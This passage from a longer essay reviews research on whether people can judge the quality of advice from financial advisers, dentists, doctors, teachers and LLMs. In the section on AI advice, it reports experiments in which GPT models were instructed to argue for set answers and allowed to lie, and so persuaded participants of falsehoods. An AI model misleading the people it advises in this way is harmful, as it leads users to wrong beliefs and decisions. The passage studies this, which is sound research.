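The advisers also varied in age and sex, and some had "Certified Financial Planner" beside their names. This is a real qualification, but in the experiment it was unrelated to the quality of the advice. On the first topic participants heard about, advisers without the label were 4.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen (95% confidence interval about 1 to 8 points). Being older lowered an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 6 points, and giving bad advice lowered it by 63 points, about 14 times the effect of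 lacking the label.

Agnew and colleagues plausibly expect credentials to matter more outside the experiment, where good advice is harder to recognise, but an average across easy and hard topics can't confirm this. They have better evidence that people can't tell which credentials to trust. In their preliminary study, participants compared 11 financial titles, some real and some invented. Participants ranked the real title Certified Financial Planner first, but the next two, "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation", were invented. Goldman's warning that a qualification is only as reliable as the people who award it applies especially to these two titles, which nobody awards.

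### Starting with something easy

Advisers can often choose what to talk about first. Agnew and colleagues treated debt and merging accounts as easy subjects, and fund fees and spreading money across shares as hard ones. Some participants heard about an easy subject first, then both hard ones, then the other easy one. The table shows four of the patterns of advice they could receive, with letters only for reference.

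| Adviser | First subject (easy) | Second (hard) | Third (hard) | Fourth (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| B | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| D | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Participants rated advisers like B about as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers like A, although half of B's advice was bad. This doesn't prove that first impressions matter, because people who couldn't judge the hard subjects could have assessed only two recommendations from each adviser, and both were good.

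Comparing advisers C and D is a fairer test because each gave good advice on one easy and one hard subject, and bad advice on the others. Participants rated advisers who started well, like C, higher than those who started badly, like D. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of the research, also reports that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) use a model by the economists Fryer, Harms and Jackson to explain how this could happen. Suppose good advisers give good advice 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, and a client thinks her adviser is equally likely to be either. If his first recommendation is clearly good, she should be 75% sure that he is a good adviser. If she can't judge his next two, she should still be 75% sure.

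But suppose she forms an opinion of him after each recommendation and then remembers only that opinion. Since she already thinks he is good, she takes the next unclear recommendation as good and becomes 90% sure that he is a good adviser. After another, she is 96% sure. If he then makes a clear mistake, she will still be 90% sure, when she should be back at 50%. A client whose adviser started with a clear mistake would be only 4% sure that he is good after the same two unclear recommendations.

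The client is right to take her adviser more seriously on hard subjects after he was right about an easy one, but she is wrong to count advice she couldn't check as further proof that he is good. Almost two-thirds of participants in the 2018 study made choices that fit this pattern. In an experiment with 2,003 people, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that those most likely to pay a bad adviser were younger, more trusting and more impulsive, and knew less about money and numbers.

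Even the first success may be only weak evidence that an adviser is good. Suppose 95% of good advisers and 85% of bad ones would tell you to pay off a credit card. This advice would multiply the odds that your adviser is good by only 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.12, so it would take about six such answers to double the odds. The opposite advice would cut the odds to a third of what they were, so participants were right to judge advisers harshly for getting an easy question wrong.

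Advisers can also make a good first impression without giving any advice. *Trust is a two way street* reports that people took more advice from advisers who had first shown trust in them. As a result, they made fuller use of good advice but also relied too much on bad advice.

On the easy subjects, the good advice was also what most people already believed, so we can't tell from Agnew's experiments whether participants rewarded advisers for being right or for agreeing with them. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, a randomised trial, Schoar and Sun (2025) found that investors rated advice more highly when it matched their views. But investors' beliefs also moved towards the advice they received, so people may learn something from advice they rate poorly.

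### The Expert and the Charlatan

To test whether people prefer accuracy or agreement, researchers need advice that is popular but wrong. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020), in *The Expert and The Charlatan*, found such advice in economics, where the public and professional economists often disagree. They wrote 11 multiple-choice questions about economic policy and counted an answer as correct only if at least 70% of a sample of academic economists agreed on it.

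Two computer programs acted as advisers. The "Expert" had an 85% chance of giving the correct answer to each question. The "Charlatan" always gave the answer that had been most popular in an earlier trial with ordinary people in Greece, which was correct on six of the 11 questions. Participants in Britain did three things:

1. They answered each question and then saw both advisers' answers, without reasons. They knew that one adviser was right 85% of the time and the other 55%, but not which was which.
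2. They chose one adviser to answer all 11 questions for them, and earned 80p for each correct answer.
3. They went through the questions again with an adviser answering for them. This time they learned the correct answer after each question and could switch advisers.

In the second stage, participants would earn £7.48 on average by choosing the Expert and £4.80 by choosing the Charlatan, but they overwhelmingly chose the Charlatan. Alysandratos and colleagues estimate that bad choices cost people about 40% of the most they could have earned in the experiments.

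The choice makes sense if participants picked the adviser who agreed with them more often. In the Greek trial, an average of 63% of people chose the most popular answer. If the British participants answered in the same way and spread their other answers evenly, each would have agreed with the Charlatan on about seven questions and with the Expert on about four. They would have answered only about 40% of the questions correctly, and the Charlatan would have shared many of their mistakes.

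Someone who knows only that one adviser is more accurate may reasonably take agreement as a good sign. But Alysandratos and colleagues had also told most participants that the less accurate adviser, the Charlatan, gave popular answers, and how popular those answers were. These participants could have worked out that the adviser who agreed with them more was probably the worse one. On the assumptions above, choosing the other one would have led them to the Expert about nine times in ten, but the vast majority didn't choose the Expert.

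Learning the correct answers helped participants only slowly and in part. The less accurate adviser was wrong 45% of the time and the other 15%, so each wrong answer should have tripled the odds that a participant had chosen the less accurate one. Someone who started with no idea which adviser was which, and stayed with the Charlatan through six right answers and five wrong ones, should have ended about 95% sure that it was the less accurate adviser. Participants switched much more slowly than that. Their behaviour was best fitted by a simple model in which people gradually move towards whatever has worked but are reluctant to change.

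Feedback worked better for Jaquiery and Yeung, whose participants mostly chose the accurate adviser over the agreeing one when they had learned the right answers. This may be because they received feedback while getting to know the advisers, whereas participants in the economics experiment received it only after committing to an adviser. People may also have held stronger views about trade or prices than about dots.

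Some participants may have doubted that the economists were right. That would be a good reason to disagree with the official answers, but it wouldn't justify choosing the Charlatan, because those answers determined the payments.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The preference for popular answers was the most harmful mistake in these experiments, but its harm depends on how often popular beliefs are wrong. They were wrong on five of these 11 questions. If they had been wrong on only one, the Charlatan would have been right 91% of the time and a better choice than the Expert. The preference is therefore most dangerous on subjects where experts have learned something that most people find hard to believe.

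Alysandratos and colleagues also deliberately left out the credentials, reputations and arguments that might help a real expert. In Agnew's experiments, where advisers gave reasons, most people chose correctly on all four subjects. That doesn't prove the reasons helped, because nobody heard the same recommendations without them, and many participants must have already known that credit card debt is expensive. The economics experiment would be worth repeating with an expert who explains why the popular answer is wrong.

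Credentials are probably a better guide in ordinary life than in Agnew's experiment, where the researchers assigned them regardless of the advice. A long list of suggestions may be more useful to someone who can keep it and try a new suggestion each week than to someone with a minute to find words in a grid.

First impressions could do more harm outside the laboratory, because an adviser who wants to win trust can start with easy questions. Clients may not discover later mistakes for years, if ever. Agnew and colleagues note that people rarely have to choose a mortgage or a retirement investment, and often learn the results late.

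People might also take more care when more is at stake. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) tested this with data from a Norwegian television game show. Its results suggest that tightly controlled laboratory studies may not accurately reflect how people take advice in public when the stakes are high.

Like Agnew's participants, the daughter has the advantage of having heard two people disagree, so she can compare their reasons. She could learn more by asking both to predict something she can check within a few weeks, such as whether her father will manage the morning routine with one visitor, and writing down each prediction before she finds out.

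## Field studies of clients, patients and students

Researchers running an experiment know how good the advice is, but a client outside the lab may never find out. Suppose a dentist fills a tooth that didn't need filling. The tooth doesn't hurt afterwards, so the patient thinks the treatment worked. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it, but the patient has to rely on what the dentist told him.

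The seller of a credence good often diagnoses the problem too, and so decides how much the customer needs. He can sell too much or too little, or charge for work he hasn't done. Customers who don't notice will come back and recommend him to their friends. A daughter who takes a doctor's advice to move her father into a care home is in much the same position. If her father stays well, she will probably be grateful, even if he would have stayed just as well in his flat.

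### Visitors whose problem is already known

Researchers can test this kind of advice with an audit study, in which they send experts a visitor whose needs they have already established. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) reports an audit study of dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. The visitor, a man in his twenties, had a shallow patch of decay between two teeth, but it had not gone through the enamel. Four dentists helping with the study examined him and independently agreed that he needed no treatment, in line with Swiss guidelines. In 2016 he showed each of 180 dentists the same X-ray. The researchers had picked these dentists at random from the 865 in the canton.

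Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling (95% confidence interval about 22% to 35%). Their recommendations ranged from one filling to six and covered 13 different teeth. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, or about $550 at the time.

A second opinion would have been useful. If one dentist had told a patient like him that he needed a filling, another dentist picked at random would have had a 72% chance of telling him that he didn't. If they disagreed, he would have known that the diagnosis was in doubt, but he would still have had to decide which dentist to believe.

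The four helpers thought the case left hardly any room for honest error, so the needless fillings look more like salesmanship than mistakes. Dentists who recommended them could offer an appointment after about six working days on average, compared with ten for the others, so they may have been trying to fill empty hours. But they may also have had shorter waits because worse dentists attract fewer patients. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that patients can't detect overtreatment and so can't leave because of it, but they had no good measure of what patients thought of each dentist.

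On half of the visits, the man mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. This made almost no difference, as 27% of dentists recommended a filling when he mentioned it and 29% did when he didn't.

Showing some medical knowledge had a much larger effect in China, where Janet Currie and colleagues sent students with flu-like complaints to hospital doctors who received kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. When the students showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share prescribed antibiotics fell from 64% to 39%. Gottschalk and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge involved. Anyone can learn that antibiotics don't cure flu, but reading about fillings doesn't enable patients to interpret their own X-rays.

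That is plausible, but the Zurich study was too small to establish it. If the dentists' rate had fallen by the same proportion as the Chinese rate, it would have dropped from 29% to about 18%, and a study of 180 visits would probably miss a drop of that size.

Knowledgeable advisers can still give poor advice. Jishnu Das and colleagues sent trained patients with the symptoms of one of three diseases to health providers in India, and 70% of the providers gave some unnecessary treatment. Private providers, most of whom had no medical qualifications, treated the patients about as well as public ones did because they made more effort. Doctors who worked in both kinds of clinic did better on every measure in the private one. So a patient who knew exactly how good a doctor was in general could still misjudge the advice the doctor would give at a particular visit.

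Families have the best chance of catching mistakes that concern the patient's circumstances. Saul Weiner and colleagues reported in 2010 on about 400 visits by actors posing as patients to 111 American doctors. The doctors planned the right care in 73% of straightforward cases, 38% of cases with a medical complication, and 22% of cases where the complication lay in the patient's circumstances. In one case, a man's asthma had got worse because he had lost his job and could no longer afford his medicine. The actor hinted at the job loss, and a doctor who didn't follow it up might prescribe more of the drug the man wasn't taking. Relatives who know of such circumstances can mention them without waiting for the doctor to ask.

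### Advisers with something to sell

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, used the same method to test whether financial advisers correct their clients' mistakes. Trained visitors held 284 meetings with advisers in the Boston area and described different investments as their own. Some claimed to have been chasing returns, which means moving money into whatever has gone up recently. This habit is bad for clients but benefits advisers who earn money when clients trade. Others claimed to hold a lot of their employer's shares, which is risky because they could lose their job and their savings together. A third group described a broad mix of index funds with very low fees, which most economists would recommend.

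If the advisers had acted purely in their clients' interests, they would have discouraged the first two groups and left the third alone. Instead, they encouraged visitors to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments for a higher fee, even on visitors who started with a cheap, well-spread portfolio.

Clients would have trouble noticing the harm. Suppose two people each invest $100,000 for 20 years in funds that earn 6% a year before fees, and one of them pays an extra 1% a year. She will end up with about $265,000, which is 17% less than the other's $321,000, but she will see only that her money has more than doubled.

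Bad financial advice may reflect advisers' own mistaken beliefs rather than cheating. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared how Canadian advisers invested their own money with what they told their clients to do. The advisers typically followed their own advice. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive actively managed funds and held too narrow a range of investments. Their net returns were −3% a year, about the same as their clients'. They kept investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

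CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor’s Personal Investing Performance?* gives figures from a 2017 draft that covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. Adjusted for risk, the advisers' returns before fees were slightly worse than their clients'.

*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the same research, found trades that served only the adviser's interests. But differences in advisers' beliefs explained most of the variation in what they earned.

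Clients can lose money by following an adviser who sincerely believes in his bad advice, and looking for signs of dishonesty won't protect them. He has nothing to hide, so he won't look shifty, and if a client asks whether he invests his own money the same way, he can truthfully say yes. Goldman's advice to look for conflicts of interest may still help, because a company that earns its money from commissions has good reason to hire people who believe in what it sells.

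### Poor advice and happy clients

Few field studies measure both the quality of advice and what the clients who received it thought of it. Audits can't show how well clients judge advice, because the visitor posing as a client already knows the right answer. Client surveys record impressions but usually don't check the advice. The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, measured both in 2012 with 64 people who had sought retirement advice on their own initiative and chosen their own advisers.

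ASIC graded each piece of advice against benchmarks it had drawn up with a group of 12 people, including industry and consumer representatives. It graded two pieces as good (3%), 37 as adequate (58%) and 25 as poor (39%). The poor advice failed the legal requirement that an adviser have a reasonable basis for a recommendation. InvestSMART, an Australian investment website, reported that 86% of clients rated their advice as good quality and 5% as poor, and that about 81% trusted their adviser "a lot".

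Of the 64 clients, 86% called their advice good and only nine did not. Even if all nine were among the 25 who received poor advice, the other 16 still thought it was good. Only about three clients called their advice poor, so at least 22 of the 25 did not recognise that theirs was.

The clients may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If all nine doubters had received poor advice, clients accepted all of the acceptable advice and 64% of the poor advice. If the doubts were unrelated to the quality of the advice, clients had no such ability. In either case, a client's satisfaction was weak evidence that the advice was acceptable. The chance of having received acceptable advice was 61% among all clients and at most 71% (39 of 55) among satisfied ones.

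The clients and ASIC may also have meant different things by quality. A client who leaves a meeting less worried about retirement has gained something, even if ASIC would fail the plan. But many of the faults ASIC found would have mattered to any client. Some advisers did not discuss the client's debts, and about 44% of the written plans did not consider how long the client's money would last.

Clients could have noticed that last omission without knowing anything about investing. They probably missed it because nobody had told them to look for it. A short list of questions that any good plan must answer might therefore help more than a course in finance, though ASIC didn't test this.

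ASIC's commissioner, Peter Kell, was not surprised by the ratings and said that people who thoroughly understand personal finance are less likely to need a planner. This is an example of Socrates' problem, that people who lack expertise have trouble judging who has it.

### What patients can see

In 2006, John Chang and colleagues found little sign that patients could judge the technical quality of their care, even though patients often feel better or worse within days and so have more evidence than investors do. They studied 236 vulnerable older people in two American health plans. They checked whether doctors had done what experts recommend for 22 conditions, including falls, and compared the results with the patients' own ratings of their care.

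Patients who thought their doctor communicated well gave higher ratings, but the ratings were not significantly related to the technical quality of the care. With 236 patients, the study would probably have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.13, so patients may have noticed technical quality a little.

Online ratings of individual doctors seem to be no better a guide to quality. In 2016 Kanu Okike and colleagues compared the ratings of 614 American heart surgeons with their patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and found no significant correlation. This may be partly because few people leave ratings. In the Zurich study, 61% of the dentists had no rating on Google and 90% had fewer than three.

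Ratings of whole hospitals are more accurate. In 2012, Felix Greaves and colleagues compared 10,274 online ratings of 146 English hospital trusts with official statistics. Trusts that patients recommended more often had lower death rates (a correlation of about −0.2) and fewer readmissions (about −0.3). At −0.2, the better rated of two trusts would have the lower death rate about 56% of the time. Each trust had about 70 ratings on average, enough for unusually harsh and generous ratings to partly cancel out.

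Also in 2012, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study that followed about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent more on health care and prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter, and were 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Perhaps doctors please patients by giving them the tests and drugs they ask for, some of which do harm.

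Fenton and colleagues adjusted for people's health and habits as far as their data allowed. But seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may become fond of them. If the survey missed some of that illness, higher satisfaction could predict death without contributing to it.

Confounding can work in the other direction too. A patient who recovers for reasons unrelated to the doctor may well give the doctor the credit, which would make good ratings correlate with good outcomes. Hospital surveys also leave out patients who die.

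A 2013 review of 55 studies by Cathal Doyle and colleagues found that better patient experiences generally went with safer and more effective care, which is evidence against Fenton's conclusion. The disagreement depends partly on what researchers ask. Many of the studies in the review asked about things a patient can see, such as whether a doctor explained the treatment or listened to an answer. These are part of good care and affect whether people take their medicine, but a patient can report them accurately without knowing whether the medicine was the right one.

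So the daughter can take other families' reviews seriously when they say the doctor explains things well and returns calls. The reviews are much weaker evidence about whether he tends to send people into care homes too soon.

### What students can see

Universities have studied this question longer than hospitals have, because many of them use student ratings to decide whom to promote. Students, like people taking advice, rate someone who knows more than they do. Researchers favour large courses in which several teachers each teach a separate class and all the students sit the same exam. They then correlate the classes' average teacher ratings with their average exam scores.

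In 1981 Peter Cohen combined the results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and their classes' exam results. If that is right, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the class with better exam results about 64% of the time. Defenders of student ratings relied on this finding for many years.

Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez re-analysed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that the reported correlation between student ratings and learning was not real. Many of the courses had only a few teachers. In a course with five teachers, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 in a course with 30. If researchers and journals tend to leave insignificant results unpublished, the small studies that do appear will greatly exaggerate the link. The large studies had found little or no correlation.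 After adding newer studies, Uttl and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and learning, and estimated that ratings explain at most about 1% of the differences in learning. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, at which the better rated of two teachers would have the better results only 53% of the time.

This is a strong criticism of Cohen's average, but it doesn't prove that students can't recognise good teaching. Teachers of the same course usually follow the same syllabus and may differ little in quality, which makes any correlation smaller. But some of the remaining correlation may come from the students. A class of able students may enjoy the course, praise the teacher and do well in the exam, whoever teaches them. Students may also rate teachers more highly when they expect better grades from them.

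The United States Air Force Academy assigns students to teachers at random, which removes the worry that some teachers are rated highly because they have abler classes. In a 2010 paper, Scott Carrell and James West used the academy's records of more than 10,000 students. Teachers whose students did better in the course's own exam received higher ratings. But students of higher-rated teachers tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses that built on the first one.

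Carrell and West suspect that some teachers coached students for the exam, while others gave them a deeper understanding, which took more work and helped them only later. The students rated their teachers at the end of the first course, before they could tell which kind of teaching they had received. If Carrell and West are right, ratings collected two years later might have been more accurate.

In a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, physics students at Harvard University attended either a polished lecture or a class in which they worked through the problems themselves. Those who worked through the problems did better on a test of the material but felt that they had learned less. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that they weren't learning. Somebody who asks an adviser hard questions and finds the conversation tiring may also underestimate how much they learned from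 it.

### Telling clients about a conflict of interest

Clients who can't judge advice might still discount it when they know the adviser has something to gain. Regulators often require advisers to disclose their interests for this reason. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the idea in 2005 by asking people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely before sending a suggestion.

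When the advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know this, they suggested about $20. When the guessers did know, the advisers suggested about $24. The advisers may have raised their suggestions because they expected the guessers to discount them, or may have felt that misleading someone who had been warned was acceptable.

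The guessers discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, although they now had better reason to be suspicious. To correct for the bias properly, they needed to know its size, but they learned from the disclosure only that it existed. The advisers earned more than when the conflict was secret, and the guessers earned less.

Warning people about an adviser's conflict of interest can also make them more likely to follow his advice, even though they trust it less, as Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in six experiments published in 2013. In the basic version, people chose between two lotteries, and an adviser recommended the worse one because he would be paid if they took it. When he disclosed this, people trusted the recommendation less, but more of them followed it.

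They felt pressure to say yes for two reasons. Once they knew that the adviser wanted the payment, saying no meant denying it to him. It also looked like an accusation that the money had affected his advice. Without the disclosure, they could have said no without implying that.

If this explanation is right, the pressure should weaken when refusing is less awkward, and it did. People complied less when they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, when the adviser didn't know that they knew, when they could decide in private, and when they had a chance to change their minds later. If an agency offers to find the father a care home, and its representative mentions in person that the home will pay her a fee, the daughter would do well to say she will think about it and email her answer the next day.

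Patients may react less strongly to disclosure than people in a laboratory. In 2021 Susannah Rose and colleagues reported on a trial with about 1,900 patients of an American hospital system, some of whom received a letter about their doctor's payments from industry before an appointment. Patients learned about the payments from the letter, but it didn't change how much they trusted the doctor or whether they turned up. The trial didn't measure whether they followed the doctor's advice, so it can't show whether disclosure makes them more likely to do so.

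Disclosure seems to work better when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's 2014 experiments, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the arrangement that created it, and then gave better advice. A doctor who would be embarrassed to tell patients about a drug company's payments can refuse them, but a hospital doctor who recommends a care home when his ward is short of beds can't get rid of his conflict so easily.

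## AI advice on questions with known answers

Clients and patients rarely find out whether the advice they received was good, and many people who consult an LLM don't either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by controlling how often an AI assistant was right and whether people learned the correct answers.

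They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics and probability. One asks whether the water in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down.) Participants got about half of the questions right. The experiments went like this:

1. Participants answered all 30 questions and said how sure they were of each answer.
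2. They discussed one of the questions with the assistant by text message for up to five minutes. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer and had given it permission to lie.
3. They answered the question again. Those in the feedback groups then saw the correct answer.
4. They did the same with three more questions. They had felt sure of their first answers to all four questions, but had got two right and two wrong. The "helpful" assistant argued for the correct answer all four times, the "mixed" assistant twice and the "unhelpful" assistant never.
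5. In a fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer.

The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question in the first three experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and students at an American university.

| Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | People | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
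| Unsure | Yes | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Yes | 106 | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right | No | 97 | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce how often people followed the assistant. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. With only 97 people, the true gap could range from about 10 points in the helpful assistant's favour to about 30 points against it. In the second row, nearly everyone followed every assistant, which left little room for a difference to appear. So people may learn a little without feedback, but clearly much less than with it.

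The 67% who followed the helpful assistant in the third row gave up a right answer for a wrong one, because the assistant was arguing for a falsehood. They still had good reason to follow it, since it had just been right four times out of four, and participants who were at least 90% sure of an answer to one of these questions were wrong 45% of the time. The 21% who followed the unhelpful assistant are harder to excuse, since it had been wrong every time and there were only two answers to choose from. In the first experiment, 61% followed the unhelpful assistant after seeing it be wrong four times.

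The experiments were a particularly hard test for people without feedback. Each participant had been right about two of the first four questions, and every assistant agreed with two of their answers, whether it was always right or always wrong. Participants therefore couldn't identify a bad assistant by counting how often it agreed with them, which is probably how people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments learned about advisers without feedback. They could judge it only by its arguments. Someone who is usually right about a subject would find it easier to notice a bad assistant.

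In the third experiment, people could to some extent tell the assistant's true claims from its false ones. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations and they received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time with true claims and 48% of the time with false ones. But people who had seen only false claims trusted the assistant just as much in the fifth conversation as everyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

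Participants also judged the assistant's reliability more accurately than their use of its advice would suggest. In the second experiment, they correctly said that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet they followed both equally often. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be trustworthy on other subjects, unlike one that is trying to mislead people.

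Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only four short conversations by which to judge the assistant. People with money at stake, or months of experience with one model, might do better.

### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and recruited 386 adults online. 123 of them acted as advisers, and the other 263 received advice from either a human adviser or GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

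This doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines. The instructions said only that they would talk to "an advisor". Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed that their advisor was an AI system, but so did about half of those who talked to a person.

The human advisers were also ordinary participants, not experts, and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. About half the time, it was not the answer they had chosen themselves. When defending a correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The comparison therefore shows how GPT-5 does against a stranger who knows no more than the person being advised, but very little about how it would do against a doctor.

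Poor explanations may also be why a good record didn't help the human advisers, since people may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer reached for a silly reason. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed GPT-5 if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% if it had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

### Asking an LLM for medical advice

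Jones and colleagues often instructed their assistants to mislead people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs without such instructions. In this 2024 trial by Oxford researchers, 1,298 adults in Britain imagined themselves in medical situations such as having a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

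Three groups of participants used an LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full description of each case directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
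| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an LLM chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but they were better at identifying relevant conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of them did so.

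The models did worse partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that lacked necessary details. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% when given the full description. The daughter could easily ask an LLM why her father keeps falling without mentioning his new tablets, because she doesn't know that tablets can make people unsteady.

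Of the people who received a relevant suggestion, at most about half included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of these were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would be expected to match the models' 34%, so people's own judgement added very little.

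The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have noticed the inconsistency from a single conversation, but asking again in different words might have revealed it. One participant seems to have tried another sensible check, holding back a detail and using it later to test the model's suggestions.

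In the University of Oxford's announcement, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial somewhat supports this, but it doesn't show that LLMs led people to choose worse care than they would have with a search engine. Participants were also acting out a written case. Someone who is really ill has no written description of their symptoms to work from, but knows their own body and has more reason to be careful.

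Newer models might do better, particularly if they ask about missing symptoms as a doctor would. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the people who use them will benefit. Developers can't find out by having another LLM play the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

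### Rating accurate and inaccurate answers

People have trouble judging an LLM's medical answers even when they only have to read them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from an online health service. They then used GPT-3 to write another answer to each question. Four doctors graded the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate. In one experiment, 96 people read a selection of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

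| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If we treat "valid" as accepting the advice, people accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the less accurate ones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.52. Someone with that ability who saw one answer of each kind would pick the accurate one about 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because the experiment used only 30 answers of each kind, and the answers were to different questions.

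*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in NEJM AI in 2025, offers weaker evidence of overtrust than its title suggests. An answer could count as less accurate even if one doctor approved of it and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been reasonable. The doctors grading the answers also knew that AI had written them. When six other doctors graded the AI answers and the replies written by doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. So the public may not have been wrong to rate the AI answers as highly as the doctors'.

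Shekar and colleagues tested only GPT-3, but they expect the findings to apply to newer models because these can also produce false information. However, a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones might be easier to spot if they stand out or harder if only the subtle ones are left.

### The model's confidence and the user's

To generate an answer, an LLM calculates probabilities for different possible words. Researchers can use these to measure how confident the model is, which gives some indication of whether the answer is right. The user sees only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the probability behind it was 95% or 40%.

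Steyvers and colleagues compared this hidden confidence with the confidence of people who had read the model's answer and explanation. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. They measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

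People also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, so the models were wrong much more often than usual. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of these exam questions right. A user who expected the model's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident in this study.

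In a second set of experiments, people saw a long explanation, a short one or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. People were more confident in the model's answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Readers of the Word Scramble tips made a similar mistake when they judged advice with more suggestions to be better.

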